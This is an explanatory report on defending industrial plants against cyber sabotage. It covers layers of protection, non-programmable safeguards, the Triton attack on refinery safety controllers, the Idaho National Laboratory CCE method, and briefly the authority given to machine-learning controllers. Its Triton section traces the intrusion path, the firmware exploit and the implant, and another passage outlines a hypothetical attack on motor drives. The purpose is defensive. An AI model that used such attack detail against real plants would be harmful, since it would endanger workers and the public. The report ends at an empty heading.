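# Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering and protection that software cannot command

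## What stands between a control error and an accident?

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) is a method for protecting power grids, chemical plants, water works and similar installations against cyber attack. The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory developed it. Engineers assume that a skilled attacker is already inside the computers that run the plant. They identify the worst physical events the attacker could cause, then change the plant so that no software command can cause them. The strongest changes rely on equipment that takes no commands, such as a valve held shut by a spring until the pressure overcomes it, a thin metal disc that bursts, or a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

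Such equipment also matters to plants controlled by machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. In both cases the plant may receive a bad command, and other equipment has to keep that command from bursting a vessel or poisoning a water supply. Plants guard against both bad commands and broken parts by putting several protections one behind another.

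### One vessel and its layers

One example is a closed steel vessel half full of solvent, heated by steam flowing through a coil inside it. Vapour boils off and leaves through a pipe at the top. The pressure depends on the balance between heat going in and vapour going out. If too much steam enters the coil, or something blocks the outlet, the pressure climbs until the steel gives way.

In normal running a control loop holds the pressure steady. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the parts of such a loop (operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or move physical things). A sensor measures a physical property, here the pressure. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target pressure, and works out a correction. An actuator makes the correction. On this vessel it is a valve on the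 steam line, but elsewhere it might be a pump or a circuit breaker. Operators watch the loop on a screen and can change the setpoint there. In a larger plant a supervisory controller sends setpoints to many such loops. These computers, controllers and instruments make up the process control system.

Suppose a steam vessel has a setpoint of 6 bar, about six times atmospheric pressure, and its designers built it to hold 10. (The figures are invented, but the order of events is typical.) The vessel itself is the innermost layer of protection. If its steel were thick enough for the highest pressure the steam could ever produce, no control error could burst it, but that much steel is expensive on a large vessel. The next layer is the process control system, which corrects most disturbances before anyone notices them.

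At 7 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator can shut the steam off by hand. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, this counts as a layer of protection only if there is an actual alarm, not just a reading on a display, in a place where someone is always on duty. The operator must also be trained and have roughly twenty minutes to respond before the hazard occurs.

At 8 bar the safety instrumented system acts. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. On the vessel, it shuts a second valve in the steam line. Engineers call such an automatic shutdown a trip. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that plants label the alarm threshold "high" and the trip threshold "high high". The logic today is usually a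 programmable controller, a small industrial computer. The valve is usually fail-safe, meaning that a spring closes it if power or air pressure is lost. The drawback is that a dead power supply also stops a healthy plant. A shutdown when nothing was wrong with the process is called a spurious trip.

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes interlocks from trips. A trip reacts after the process has left its safe range, whereas an interlock prevents an operator or controller from taking the action that would cause the problem. On the vessel, an interlock could keep the steam valve shut whenever the outlet valve is shut.

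If the pressure still climbs, the relief valve opens at 10 bar and sends vapour to a flare, where it burns. The pressure itself lifts the valve against its spring, without any electronics. If the pressure rises further, the steel may leak or tear, and the remaining layers only limit the damage: gas detectors, an emergency shutdown that cuts power to prevent sparks, walls that hold the spill, firefighting and evacuation. The physical layers in this last group are called containment.

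### When two layers are really one

A protective device may sit idle for years before a demand, an occasion on which it has to act. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it then does nothing. If two layers fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail on the same demand is the product of their individual chances, P(A) × P(B), so a plant can build good protection from several imperfect layers. But if both layers depend on one shared part that fails with probability *s*, the chance of losing both is at least *s*, however reliable the other parts are.

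HSE defines independence as the ability of a system to act alone, without depending on or being influenced by other protective measures, control systems or common utilities. In hardware, according to Lundteigen, this means each system needs its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as valves or breakers.

Layers of protection can fail together when they share a sensor. To save money, the vessel's owner uses one pressure sensor for the controller, the alarm and the safety system. Residue plugs the narrow tube between the vessel and the sensor, trapping a pressure of 5.8 bar in it. That reading is just under the controller's setpoint, so the controller keeps opening the steam valve further as the real pressure rises. The alarm, set at 7 bar, does not sound, and the safety system, set at 8 bar, does not trip. The plugged tube has caused the overpressure and disabled all three layers that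 should have prevented it.

Sharing a valve causes a similar problem. If the control system and the safety system both act on one steam valve and it sticks open, the trip command has no effect. Lundteigen notes that shutdown systems in real facilities sometimes share valves for practical reasons. Each system must still have its own solenoid valve, the small electrical valve that releases the air or hydraulic pressure and lets the main valve move. She considers this arrangement only partly independent.

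Networks and programming computers are harder to spot on a drawing of the pipework. According to NIST, designers historically kept safety instrumented systems physically and logically apart from the rest of the control system. Some newer products join the two so that information can pass from the safety side to the control side. NIST's warning is that the combination could give a sophisticated attacker access to both. The engineering workstation, the computer on which engineers write controller programs and load them, creates the same problem even where the networks look separate. If one workstation serves both systems, whoever controls it can rewrite the 6 bar loop and the 8 bar trip in one sitting. (The Triton attackers of 2017 reached a plant's safety controllers from such a workstation.)

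The operator is less independent of the control system than the layer diagram implies. Lundteigen points out that operators usually learn of trouble through the process control system and often act through it too. Norwegian offshore rules therefore require that the control room be able to bring the facility to a safe condition by hand, without relying on any programmable part. Platforms meet this requirement with a separate panel of buttons.

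Layers can also fail together if they share power supplies, cable routes or maintenance crews, and HSE asks plants to account for all of these. A second copy of a device helps against random breakdown but does little against a cause that affects both copies. HSE calls identical control processors that monitor each other "extremely vulnerable" to such causes. The remedy is diversity, which means using different technology for different layers. Norwegian rules require two independent levels of protection for process equipment, and Lundteigen reports that the usual way to comply is an instrumented shutdown system plus a mechanical relief valve.

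*Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) states that anything an independent protection layer (IPL) needs in order to work belongs inside its boundary, and its failure counts as the layer's failure. One example is a relief valve on a vessel with fire-resistant insulation. Insulation slows the boiling in a fire, so a valve that is big enough for the insulated vessel may be too small for a bare one. The cladding that keeps the insulation in place is therefore part of the pressure protection.

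Opinions differ on how much the process control system should count as protection. The Department of Energy's *FAQs for DOE-STD-1195-2011* (2015) counts it as one layer at most, however many safety loops are involved, so an extra high-pressure cutoff in the same control computer adds no credit. HSE is stricter. It tells assessors to treat a control system failure as part of how the accident starts and not to count the control system as reducing the risk. HSE's approach is the better fit where the concern is bad commands, because those come from the control system.

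### Hanford's flush valve

Even careful engineers can count protection layers that are not independent of the event they guard against. In May 2011 the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2011), an independent overseer of the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, wrote to the department about the design of the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant at Hanford, in Washington State, which is meant to turn radioactive waste into glass. The board's staff had found two places where the contractor, Bechtel National, had made this mistake.

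One case concerned a wet electrostatic precipitator, which uses water and electric charge to clean the gas coming off the glass melter. The hazard was an unplanned release of flush water, which would flood the device and block the gas path. The melter would then lose its vacuum, and gas would escape. Bechtel had a safety instrumented system to stop the water, and it also took credit for an ordinary level detector that would close a separate valve on the flush line. The staff pointed out that this ordinary valve could stick open, through a mechanical fault or a fault in the process control system, and that this one failure would both cause the flood and remove the protection.

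The other concerned a room full of safety-related electrical equipment with a high-pressure steam line running into it. Interlocks were meant to close steam valves if the room grew too hot or the pressure too high. But the valves could leak steam into the room, and the heat could then disable the interlocks. If the pipe broke inside the room upstream of the safety valve, no valve could stop the leak.

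The miscounting mattered because each extra layer had let Bechtel specify a less reliable safety instrumented system. The Board's main complaint was that nothing in the plant's formal safety basis, the set of conditions under which it may operate, protected these extra layers, so the plant could keep operating while one was out of service.

The Department of Energy accepted both findings. In its *Response to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2011), it traced them to inadequate guidance and training on what can start an accident, and conceded that the decisions rested on meeting minutes that nobody formally checked. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2014) closed the matter after Bechtel improved its hazard analysis and the department added a newer design standard to the contract. All of this happened on paper, with no attacker and no accident. Bechtel's rules already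 required independence, but the people applying them still missed a valve.

### What "non-programmable" means

Two safety controllers with separate sensors and valves are independent with respect to random faults, but someone who can send commands to both can reprogram both. Some layers of protection therefore have to be out of reach of commands. A device is non-programmable in this sense if no message or code can change its trip point and no message can block or cause its action, so that only physical work on the device can alter what it does.

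| Device on the vessel | Change the trip point? | Block the action? | Cause the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring-loaded relief valve | No | No | No |
| Pressure switch and relay that cut power to the steam valve | No | No | No |
| The same circuit, with a bypass that the control system can switch on | No | Yes | No |
| Relief valve with an added solenoid for opening it from the control room | No | No | Yes |
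| Fixed electronic trip whose pressure transmitter accepts remote settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety controller that accepts new programs over a network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The switch and relay in the second row are a hardwired interlock, a fixed circuit that stops equipment without software. The trip logic behind the transmitter may also be a plain circuit with a fixed limit, but a message that rescales the transmitter so that 9 bar reads as 6 raises that limit in practice. HSE lists accidental rescaling during maintenance among the risks of "smart" instruments, and suggests running them with a plain analogue output and no remote setting. Anyone who can move a trip point can generally also prevent a trip by moving the point out of reach, or cause one by moving it down to the present pressure.

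"Cause" here means setting the device off with a message while the process is normal. An attacker who holds the steam valve open will eventually make the relief valve lift, but that is a demand rather than a command, because the pressure really did reach 10 bar. The distinction matters because an unneeded shutdown can itself do harm. Lundteigen's example is an airbag that inflates while the car is moving.

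Some non-digital mechanisms can still be commanded by software. NIST lists relief valves, rupture discs, governors and electromechanical relays among the non-digital mechanisms that can limit the effects of an attack, but software can operate a relay if a programmable controller supplies the current to its coil. The three questions apply to the whole path from the process to the final action, much as Dowell's boundary does.

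People can still defeat protection that software cannot command, although disabling a relief valve requires someone to be next to it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) described a plant where pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and the site had disabled the relief valves because they leaked after earlier openings. The slurry in the process set solid if it stopped moving, so staff routinely overrode safeguards to keep it flowing. The damage ran to tens of millions of dollars.

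### How much a learned controller may do

The controller on the vessel's steam valve follows a rule that an engineer wrote, such as opening the valve in proportion to how far the pressure is below the setpoint. A learned controller follows a policy, which is a rule produced by training on records of the plant's past operation or in a simulation of it. Engineers choose the data and the goal, such as using the least steam per tonne of product, and training adjusts the policy's internal numbers until its choices score well against that goal.

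Such a controller can have three degrees of authority. At the lowest, it only makes recommendations on a screen, such as lowering the setpoint to 5.7 bar, which the operator can accept or decline. A bad recommendation affects the vessel only if the operator follows it. But the same operator also responds to the 7 bar alarm, and someone used to following the screen may be a weaker check than the layer diagram implies.

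At the next level, the learned controller changes setpoints itself, and the ordinary loops carry them out as they would for any supervisory controller. The engineer's rule still drives the valve. Engineers can also make the loop reject any setpoint above, say, 6.5 bar, but that limit is software, so it fails the first question of the three-part test.

At the highest degree, the policy drives the steam valve directly, with no conventional control loop underneath, so a bad output immediately becomes a bad valve position. HSE wrote that plants normally use expert systems to support operators, and that any "deductive or learning system" in direct control of a process should count as novel and needs its own risk assessment. That wording dates from when parts of the main international standard on safety electronics were still drafts.

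A controller's connections determine its degree of authority, whatever role its owner intended. An adviser on a computer that can also write to the field controllers has authority over setpoints. HSE similarly distinguishes between remote diagnostic systems that only monitor the plant, those that can operate it and those that can change its software, and asks what happens if a fault takes a system out of its restricted mode. A learned controller with access to the engineering workstation would be in the last of these classes, above all three degrees of authority, because it could change the safety system's program as well as the steam.

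## What happened in the Triton attack on safety controllers?

In 2017 intruders loaded their own code into the safety controllers of an oil refinery in Saudi Arabia. The controllers could accept new programs over a network. The malware is known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan. Midnight Blue, a security firm that analyzed the code in January 2018, called it the first publicly known malware aimed at industrial safety controllers.

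Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) gives a detailed timeline assembled from press reports, security firms' analyses and a US indictment. It names the refinery as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast.

### From May to August

By May 2017 the intruders had entered the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall. Around 29 May they used stolen administrator credentials to get from a historian, a server that archives plant data, to an engineering workstation connected to the Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers. They also left a hidden way back in.

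On 2 June the intruders loaded an early version of Triton into one controller. Within minutes the controller registered a fault and shut the refinery down. This was a spurious trip, because nothing was wrong with the process, and Schneider Electric's engineers attributed it to a mechanical failure. According to a 2019 investigation by E&E News, the engineers ran tests on site, took the controller back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The refinery restarted after a week, and the intruders stayed on the network for two more months.

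On 4 August the attackers loaded a newer version of the malware into one controller. It spread to others, and six controllers tripped. The attack did no physical damage, but the outage lasted ten days, and Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000.

Other accounts differ on several points. In *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, from the research organisation MITRE, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) cite the investigators' finding that the attackers had been on the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. They also hold that nobody has confidently identified the victim. Hart Energy reported that the indictment does not name the refinery either, though the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia. E&E News describes two emergency shutdown systems taking part of the complex offline, with at least six controllers compromised,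 while Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown in one place and a partial one in another. The laboratory is also inconsistent about the time, giving 7:43 in the evening both for the shutdown and for the attackers' installation of the new version, which then took several hours to spread.

The revenue figure of $938,000 looks far too low. The financial news site Argaam reported sales of 24,687 million riyals for the first nine months of 2017, or roughly $24 million a day, so $938,000 is less than one hour's sales. Subtracting Argaam's earlier half-year total leaves about 9,141 million riyals for the third quarter, more than the second quarter's 8,844 million despite the outage. The company may have sold from stock, or only some units may have stopped. Either way, the $938,000 figure is a poor guide to the cost of losing a refinery for ten days.

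### How the malware reached the safety logic

Engineers program a Triconex controller from a workstation, using a protocol that Schneider Electric never published. On the refinery's model, the protocol had no authentication, so the controller did not check who was sending a message. Midnight Blue notes that the owner could have set up a list of computers allowed to connect. That would not have helped much against someone who already controlled an approved workstation.

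The attackers worked out the protocol themselves and put their program on the workstation, disguised as Schneider Electric's tool for reading the controllers' logs. The program added a small piece of code to the safety program already running on the controller, much as an engineer would when changing a plant's logic without stopping it. That code exploited a flaw in the firmware, the built-in software that runs the controller, to gain full privileges. It then disabled the check that compares the firmware in memory with the stored original, and placed an implant in the firmware. Through the implant, the attackers could read, change and run code in the controller's memory whenever they liked.

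None of this changed a trip point. The implant gave the attackers a way to do so later, so it could remain in a working safety system without altering how the plant ran.

### Three processors and one program

A Triconex controller contains three main processors, which Midnight Blue describes as running separately, with no shared clock, power regulation or circuitry. Each runs the same safety program, and they compare results. If two call for a trip and one does not, the controller follows the majority. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by another security firm, adds that the controller takes the outvoted processor out of service.

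Voting among three processors works very well against random faults. Suppose each processor has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a wrong answer, and the three fail for unrelated reasons. The vote is wrong only if at least two processors are wrong together, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. But if someone loads the same malicious program into all three, they all give the same wrong answer, and adding a fourth or fifth processor running that program would not change the result.

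Redundancy caught the attack at Petro Rabigh. The controllers' redundant processors compare their programs as well as their results, and according to Idaho National Laboratory, the August shutdown came when the code in those processors failed a validation check. The controllers treated the mismatch as a fault and went to their safe state. Schneider Electric can fairly claim that its controllers worked as intended.

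The check, though, detected a disagreement between copies. E&E News attributes the discovery to glitches in the malware, and its sources believed that the attackers had not meant to trip anything. The check would not have detected a version that left three matching copies. Jeffries and colleagues expect Triton's makers to be working on a better attempt, and report that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware can do what its design implies.

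### The key on the front panel

The controller also has a physical key switch with four positions. RUN is for normal operation and makes the safety program read-only. PROGRAM lets engineers load a new one. REMOTE lets other systems change values inside the program, and STOP halts it.

At Petro Rabigh, staff had left the key on some controllers in the PROGRAM position while the plant was operating. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the attackers found that only some controllers needed a turn of the key before they would accept new code, and chose the ones that did not. (Idaho National Laboratory writes in one sentence of its account that the attackers put the key in PROGRAM themselves in August, but this conflicts with the other accounts, and an intruder working remotely cannot turn a key.) Operators saw the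 controllers' alarms on their screens, but the plant's procedures required them only to acknowledge such alarms once a day. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, which reports a briefing by Schneider Electric and the consultancy ARC Advisory Group, adds that the controller cabinets were unlocked.

Software could override the safety controller's key because the key does not disconnect anything. The firmware reads the key's position and decides what to allow, so the key is only as trustworthy as the firmware. Midnight Blue found that an instruction inside the safety program can override RUN, and that the engineering software can override STOP. Once the implant was in place, it worked in every key position.

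So the key fails the three-part test for a non-programmable device. Even with the key in RUN, a message to an infected controller can change the trip point, and the same access allows an attacker to block a trip or cause one. A key would protect the controller better if turning it physically disconnected the only circuit through which a program could arrive. Some older Triconex models had similar protection for their firmware, because updating it meant replacing memory chips by hand through an opening in the side of the module. The model at Petro Rabigh takes firmware updates over an Ethernet cable.

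### Who did it, and what they wanted

Investigators never recovered the part of Triton that would have done the damage, so nobody can say which trips the attackers meant to disable or what they would have done next. Midnight Blue's explanation for the missing part is that the targeted company discovered the attackers while they were still preparing the implant.

The attackers had also compromised the process control system, and they tried several times to put particular logic into the safety controllers when shutting them down would have been easier. Midnight Blue thinks this strengthens the case that they intended serious damage but does not settle it. E&E News reported that their ultimate goal was unknown.

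Suspicion first fell on Iran, because a group with suspected Iranian links had also probed the refinery's network. In October 2018 the security firm FireEye, whose subsidiary Mandiant had investigated the intrusion, linked the intrusion with "high confidence" to a state-owned research institute in Moscow. Part of its evidence was that someone had read public reports about Triton from an internet address registered to the institute. FireEye acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute built Triton. The US Treasury nonetheless imposed sanctions on the institute in 2020, according to E&E News.

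In March 2022 the US Department of Justice announced an indictment that a grand jury had returned the previous June. *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* names Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to stop the safety systems working while everything appeared normal, and that they tried and failed to break into a US company with similar refineries in 2018. The most serious charges carry up to 20 years in prison. The department added that an indictment is only an allegation and that defendants are presumed innocent. According to Dark Reading, the indictment also alleges that Gladkikh got back into the refinery company's network weeks after the August shutdown and looked for files on how the refinery had responded.

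There is little evidence that the malware was used again. Threatpost wrote that Triton surfaced again in 2019 at another target in the Middle East, but the Justice Department's announcement mentions no such case.

### The case for a layer that takes no commands

Triton is a favourite example for people who want at least one protective layer without software in it. Their argument has several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

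1. A skilled attacker can reach a computer that programs the safety controllers.
2. From there the attacker can change the safety logic, and the controllers' own checks may not prevent it.
3. The same attacker can reach the process control system, and so can create a demand while the safety system is disabled.
4. Some of the resulting accidents are too serious to leave to the attacker's mistakes.
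5. A non-programmable device responds to the physical condition, whatever code is running elsewhere.

The conclusion is that a plant should have such a device wherever one of those accidents is possible.

The Petro Rabigh attack showed that attackers can get that far, at least in a plant with ordinary lapses. The Idaho method assumes that they already have. Attackers are also still interested in such sites. Energy Connects' *Russian Hacker Pleads Guilty in Oil and Gas Facility Attacks* reports that, according to prosecutors, hackers got into a Ukrainian natural gas facility in September 2025.

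There is slightly less evidence for the claim about changing the safety logic. Attackers ran their own code in the controllers and could switch off one of the integrity checks, but a different check stopped them. Nobody has seen them disable a trip at a working plant. The tests that Jeffries and colleagues cite provide some of the missing evidence.

The attack is much worse than a breakdown because the attacker controls both the process control system and the safety system. A safety system that fails by chance does harm only if the plant happens to need it before someone finds the fault. An attacker with control of both systems can choose the moment, which undermines the usual risk calculations.

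Whether an accident is serious enough must be judged for each plant, and the answer will often be no. A non-programmable device must also be the right kind, large enough and in working order, and for some accidents no such device exists. Jeffries and colleagues recommend relief valves and barriers to contain spills, and suggest that safety systems can use relays instead of programmable logic.

### Would better discipline have been enough?

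Several specialists drew a simpler lesson, that the plant should have followed well-known rules. *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks* (Mostia, 2018), a safety engineer's reply to a newspaper article he considered alarmist, lists the violations. The safety and control systems shared engineering terminals, the key was in PROGRAM, the safety system was reachable from the internet, and nobody controlled the flow of data to it. Schneider Electric's Gary Williams said that following the practices in the controller's documentation and the international standards for industrial cybersecurity would have prevented the breach. Dragos judged that RUN mode would have made tampering much less likely, and recommended putting the safety controllers and their workstation behind a firewall that lets data out but no commands in.

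They are probably right about this attack. E&E News reported that the hackers could overwrite only devices left in PROGRAM, so turning a few keys out of that position would have stopped them on those days in June and August. It would also have cost almost nothing, unlike replacing a safety system's logic with relays.

The key switch gives less protection against a patient attacker. Engineers have to turn the key to PROGRAM for every genuine change, and an intruder already on the workstation could wait for that. The implant would keep working after the key went back to RUN, until someone restarted the controller. Dragos based its reading partly on the view that Triton used no inherent weakness in the product, but it wrote in December 2017 without the two files that carried out the later stages. Jeffries and colleagues describe a previously unknown firmware flaw. Dragos also reported that newer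 controllers authenticate the computers that connect to them, which closes the hole in the protocol. Authentication does less against someone using a legitimate workstation with a stolen password, as these attackers did.

Separation also makes a plant less convenient to run. With Dragos's firewall, an engineer must walk to the safety workstation to make a change. A completely separate safety network is more secure still, but the plant can then no longer use the safety sensors' readings for ordinary control. Plants connect these systems for such conveniences, and keeping them apart would depend on the same people who left the keys in PROGRAM.

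Mostia considers separation by zones and firewalls necessary but not sufficient, and lists relief valves, rupture discs and mechanical limits among the layers that stop a cyber attack from becoming an accident. He disagrees with the alarmed press coverage mainly about how close the refinery came to an explosion. He says an explosion would have required the attackers to disable the right safety function, the plant to need that function before the next proof test (the periodic check for hidden failures), and the relief valves and other layers to fail as well.

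Midnight Blue similarly warns that compromising a safety controller does not by itself defeat a plant's safety, because the plant may also have parts designed to break first, enclosures, blast dampers, alarms and emergency procedures. An attacker who wants an explosion has to understand how the parts of that particular plant work together, and most of that work would not apply to another plant. Dragos likewise says that causing a shutdown is much easier than causing damage, which requires finding a place where no physical safeguard backs up the software.

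This is a good reason to doubt the more lurid accounts of Triton, but it also supports the argument for non-programmable devices. Some of the safeguards Midnight Blue lists are physical, whereas alarms usually depend on the control system, which these attackers had also compromised. A plant that stays safe after losing its safety controllers is protected by whatever the attacker cannot reach. Idaho National Laboratory's case study traces the intrusion in detail but does not describe the relief valves or other mechanical protection on the units concerned, so we cannot tell from it how close Petro Rabigh came to disaster.

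## How does the Idaho method find the consequences worth engineering out?

CCE assumes an attacker in roughly the position the refinery's attackers had reached in August 2017, with further advantages. In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) have the team assume that adversaries already have access to the site and its computers, with every password, network address and firewall permission they need. The adversaries also understand the critical equipment well enough to misuse it and can pay for the engineers and tools the job requires. *Countering Cyber Sabotage*, Idaho National Laboratory's book on the method, also assumes that the intruders have gone undetected and use functions meant for trusted operators.

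The Triton attackers had less than CCE assumes an attacker has, and glitches in their code exposed them. A CCE team cannot count on such glitches. It also doesn't have to argue about whether a particular firewall would keep an intruder out, so it can spend its time on what an intruder could break. The work has four phases, and teams return to earlier ones when they find gaps.

### Choosing the events

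The first phase, consequence prioritisation, starts from the organisation's purpose and how much harm it could bear. Managers know best what loss would be unbearable, and the team compares their view with what damage an attacker would consider worthwhile. From this the team writes an objective, such as a sum of money, an amount of lost generating capacity or a length of outage. It also sets the scope, which is the systems it can examine. One example in the guide is an outage of transmission lines or substations that costs more than a million dollars to repair.

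The team then lists events that would cross that line. Freeman and colleagues want the list to include human errors, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as known attacks, because an attacker may be able to cause deliberately what once happened by accident. Good places to look include bottlenecks, such as a pipeline that feeds a gas-fired power station, and any device that the organisation has installed everywhere. For example, a worm that spread between smart meters could use their built-in switches to cut off customers across a whole territory. The team can also look at automation that reacts faster than people can, since false data can make it harm the plant.

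The team drops the events that no cyber attack could cause and scores the rest. This produces a ranked list of high-consequence events, which are physical events that an attacker could cause by cyber means and that would stop the organisation delivering its critical functions. Senior managers confirm the list before the next phase starts, because the later work needs their people and documents.

### A turbine without oil

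Each event gets a rating on six criteria: 0 for none, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. On safety, for example, "low" means a risk only inside the fence, "medium" a risk beyond it, and "high" a risk that may include loss of life. Each criterion also has a weight, typically from 1 to 3, according to how much the organisation cares about it. The score is then

score = 100 × (sum of weight × rating) ÷ (sum of weight × 5)

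so an event that rates high on everything scores 100%.

The laboratory's worked example is an accident that involved no attacker. A power station with three gas turbines was adding a steam turbine. While engineers were bringing the plant into service, a power interruption knocked out the control system. The steam turbine tripped, but neither the auxiliary pump that should have supplied its lubricating oil nor the emergency pump started. The oil ran out before the rotor stopped turning, which damaged the bearings, rotor, seals and blades. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million.

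| Criterion | Weight | Rating | Points | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area impacted | 3 | 1 | 3 of 15 | The utility could supply customers by other means |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 of 15 | The outage probably lasted more than a month |
| Attack breadth | 3 | 3 | 9 of 15 | Other systems and other plants could suffer the same way |
| Confidence in system integrity | 2 | 3 | 6 of 10 | Managers would have to treat the system as compromised until investigators cleared it |
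| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 of 10 | Some risk to people on site |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 of 5 | Financial recovery would take several years |
| Total | | | 38 of 70 | 54% |

The score is a weighted average, so raising a criterion's weight pulls the total towards the event's rating on that criterion. If the organisation cared more about safety and raised that weight from 2 to 3, the turbine's score would fall to 39 points of 75, or 52%, because the event rates low on safety. Cutting the weight on duration from 3 to 1 instead would lower the score more, to 28 of 60, or 47%.

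The ratings can affect the score more than the weights do. Suppose one engineer rates safety 5 instead of 1 because they think a turbine with failing bearings could kill someone nearby. With the original weights, that one disputed rating raises the score by 11 percentage points, to 46 of 70, or 66%.

Averaging can also give a low score to the kind of accident that chemical plant operators worry about most. Suppose a vessel bursts and kills a worker, but the event rates low on the other five criteria. It scores 22 of 70, or 31%, well below the turbine event. Raising the safety weight to 3 increases the score only to 36%. Teams may discard events that score below a threshold, and a threshold of 50% would discard the fatal burst and keep the turbine event.

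The weights came from specialists in the electricity industry, and Freeman and colleagues tell other organisations to set their own. Tony Turner, founder of Opswright, a company licensed to use CCE, also says in Industrial Cyber's *Harnessing power of CIE, CCE methodologies to build resilience across critical infrastructure* that the method's examples and scoring criteria are specific to electric power. A chemical plant would do better to list any event that could credibly kill someone automatically, whatever its total score.

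Critics can fairly call the scores subjective. The arithmetic treats a medium event as three times as bad as a low one, but nothing shows that it is. Freeman and colleagues ask participants who disagree to discuss the outliers and record their reasons. They also let the team change the weights if the scores come out too similar, which makes it easy to adjust the numbers until the list matches what people believed at the start. In the method's defence, the scores only sort a list, and managers see the reasons behind them. The scores are adequate for separating a ruined turbine from a day's inconvenience, but hardly for choosing between events scored at 54% and 52%.

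### Mapping the plant and attacking it on paper

In the second phase, system-of-systems analysis, the team draws a simple block diagram for each high-consequence event, starting from the component that would have to misbehave and working backwards through everything connected to it. The team collects manuals, network diagrams, access lists, maintenance practices, emergency procedures, and the names of suppliers and contractors. It then produces a system description, which records how everything relevant to the event works, where each piece of information is kept, and who can access it.

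The file the team assembles would be very useful to an attacker. Facts that are harmless individually can be revealing together. Anyone can learn that Siemens makes controllers, but a company's job advertisement for someone with Siemens experience suggests which controllers it uses. The team therefore needs a data protection plan before it collects anything. Freeman and colleagues accept that assembling the file is dangerous, but consider it more dangerous not to collect the information.

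In consequence-based targeting, the third phase, the team uses the system description to plan the attack. A finished scenario describes how the attacker reaches each target, what they do there and in what order, and what triggers the harmful code. It gives the make, model and software of every device involved. It also lists the attacker's critical needs, meaning the documents, equipment and access they would have to obtain, and the easiest place to get each one. If a fact appears both in an internal drawing and on a vendor's public website, the team cites the website.

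Reid Wightman, a security researcher, devised a hypothetical attack that shows the level of detail involved. A variable frequency drive controls a motor's speed. Engineers can program it to skip a speed at which the motor would vibrate dangerously, and Wightman's attack changes that setting so that the motor runs at that speed. In many cases an attacker could read the setting as well as change it, and so learn the harmful speed from the drive itself.

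The team looks for unverified trust, meaning reliance on something nobody checks. Software updates are a common case. In the Havex campaign of 2014, attackers altered update packages for industrial equipment and so reached machines with no internet connection.

The team also looks for choke points, the places every route to the damage has to pass through. Freeman and colleagues compare the routes to the branches of a tree, which all meet at the trunk. On the steam vessel from the start of this report, an attacker might get in with a stolen password, through a contractor's laptop or through a doctored update. Steam has to keep flowing into the coil in every case, so a device that cuts off the steam at high pressure defends against all these routes and any that nobody thought of.

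*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), an article on the laboratory's website, gives the laboratory's best public example of this narrowing. The laboratory worked with a large natural gas company to find out how an attacker could interrupt enough gas to affect power stations. The team began with thousands of miles of pipeline and ended with a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection.

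### A float switch and what it guarantees

The fourth phase, mitigations and protections, begins with the attack scenarios and the choke points. The team goes through each scenario, preferably with engineers who took no part in the earlier work and can look at it afresh. The team prefers a protection, which makes the event impossible by cyber means. If that is impractical or would cause problems of its own, they look for mitigations, which help people detect, respond to or recover from an attack.

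Freeman and colleagues use a storage tank to explain protection. A programmable controller runs the pump that fills the tank, and an overflow would be a high-consequence event. The protection is a separate float switch inside the tank that physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the liquid reaches it. An attacker can still reprogram the controller, falsify the level on the operator's screen and order the pump to run, but the pump has no electricity.

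The float switch's wiring matters as much as the float. If the switch only signaled the controller to stop the pump, an attacker who had compromised the controller could make it ignore the signal. A level alarm is also a mitigation, since someone has to notice it and act.

Detection can still help. Some months before the December 2015 attacks that cut off power in Ukraine, one power company there found an intruder in its corporate network and took action. Its response did not remove the intruder's access, but Freeman and colleagues think it may have spared the company an attack. None of the companies that lost power had detected anything beforehand.

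The float switch is meant to ensure that an attacker cannot cause the overflow "by cyber means alone". Someone at the tank could still jam the float or wire around the switch. That limit seems to conflict with the opening assumption that the adversary has physical access. The two are consistent if physical access means a way to deliver a cyber attack, such as an insider plugging a USB drive into a control computer. The plant needs guards and locks to protect against physical sabotage.

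The promise also depends on the float working. If it has stuck, the attacker's command will overfill the tank, even if the attacker does not know about the fault. The switch also does not stop liquid from arriving by another route. If a second pump fills the same tank, or liquid can run in by gravity, the designers have to interrupt those flows as well.

The team then ranks its proposals. It puts protections ahead of mitigations and considers how well each measure would work, whether attackers have already used the technique, and how hard the attack would be. Senior managers receive the resulting plan and decide what to pay for, and they may choose to accept the risk. Freeman and colleagues say that the worst case is an organisation accepting a risk it does not know about. They also want each change reviewed before anyone installs it, because a new device can bring new hazards.

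### The wider set of principles

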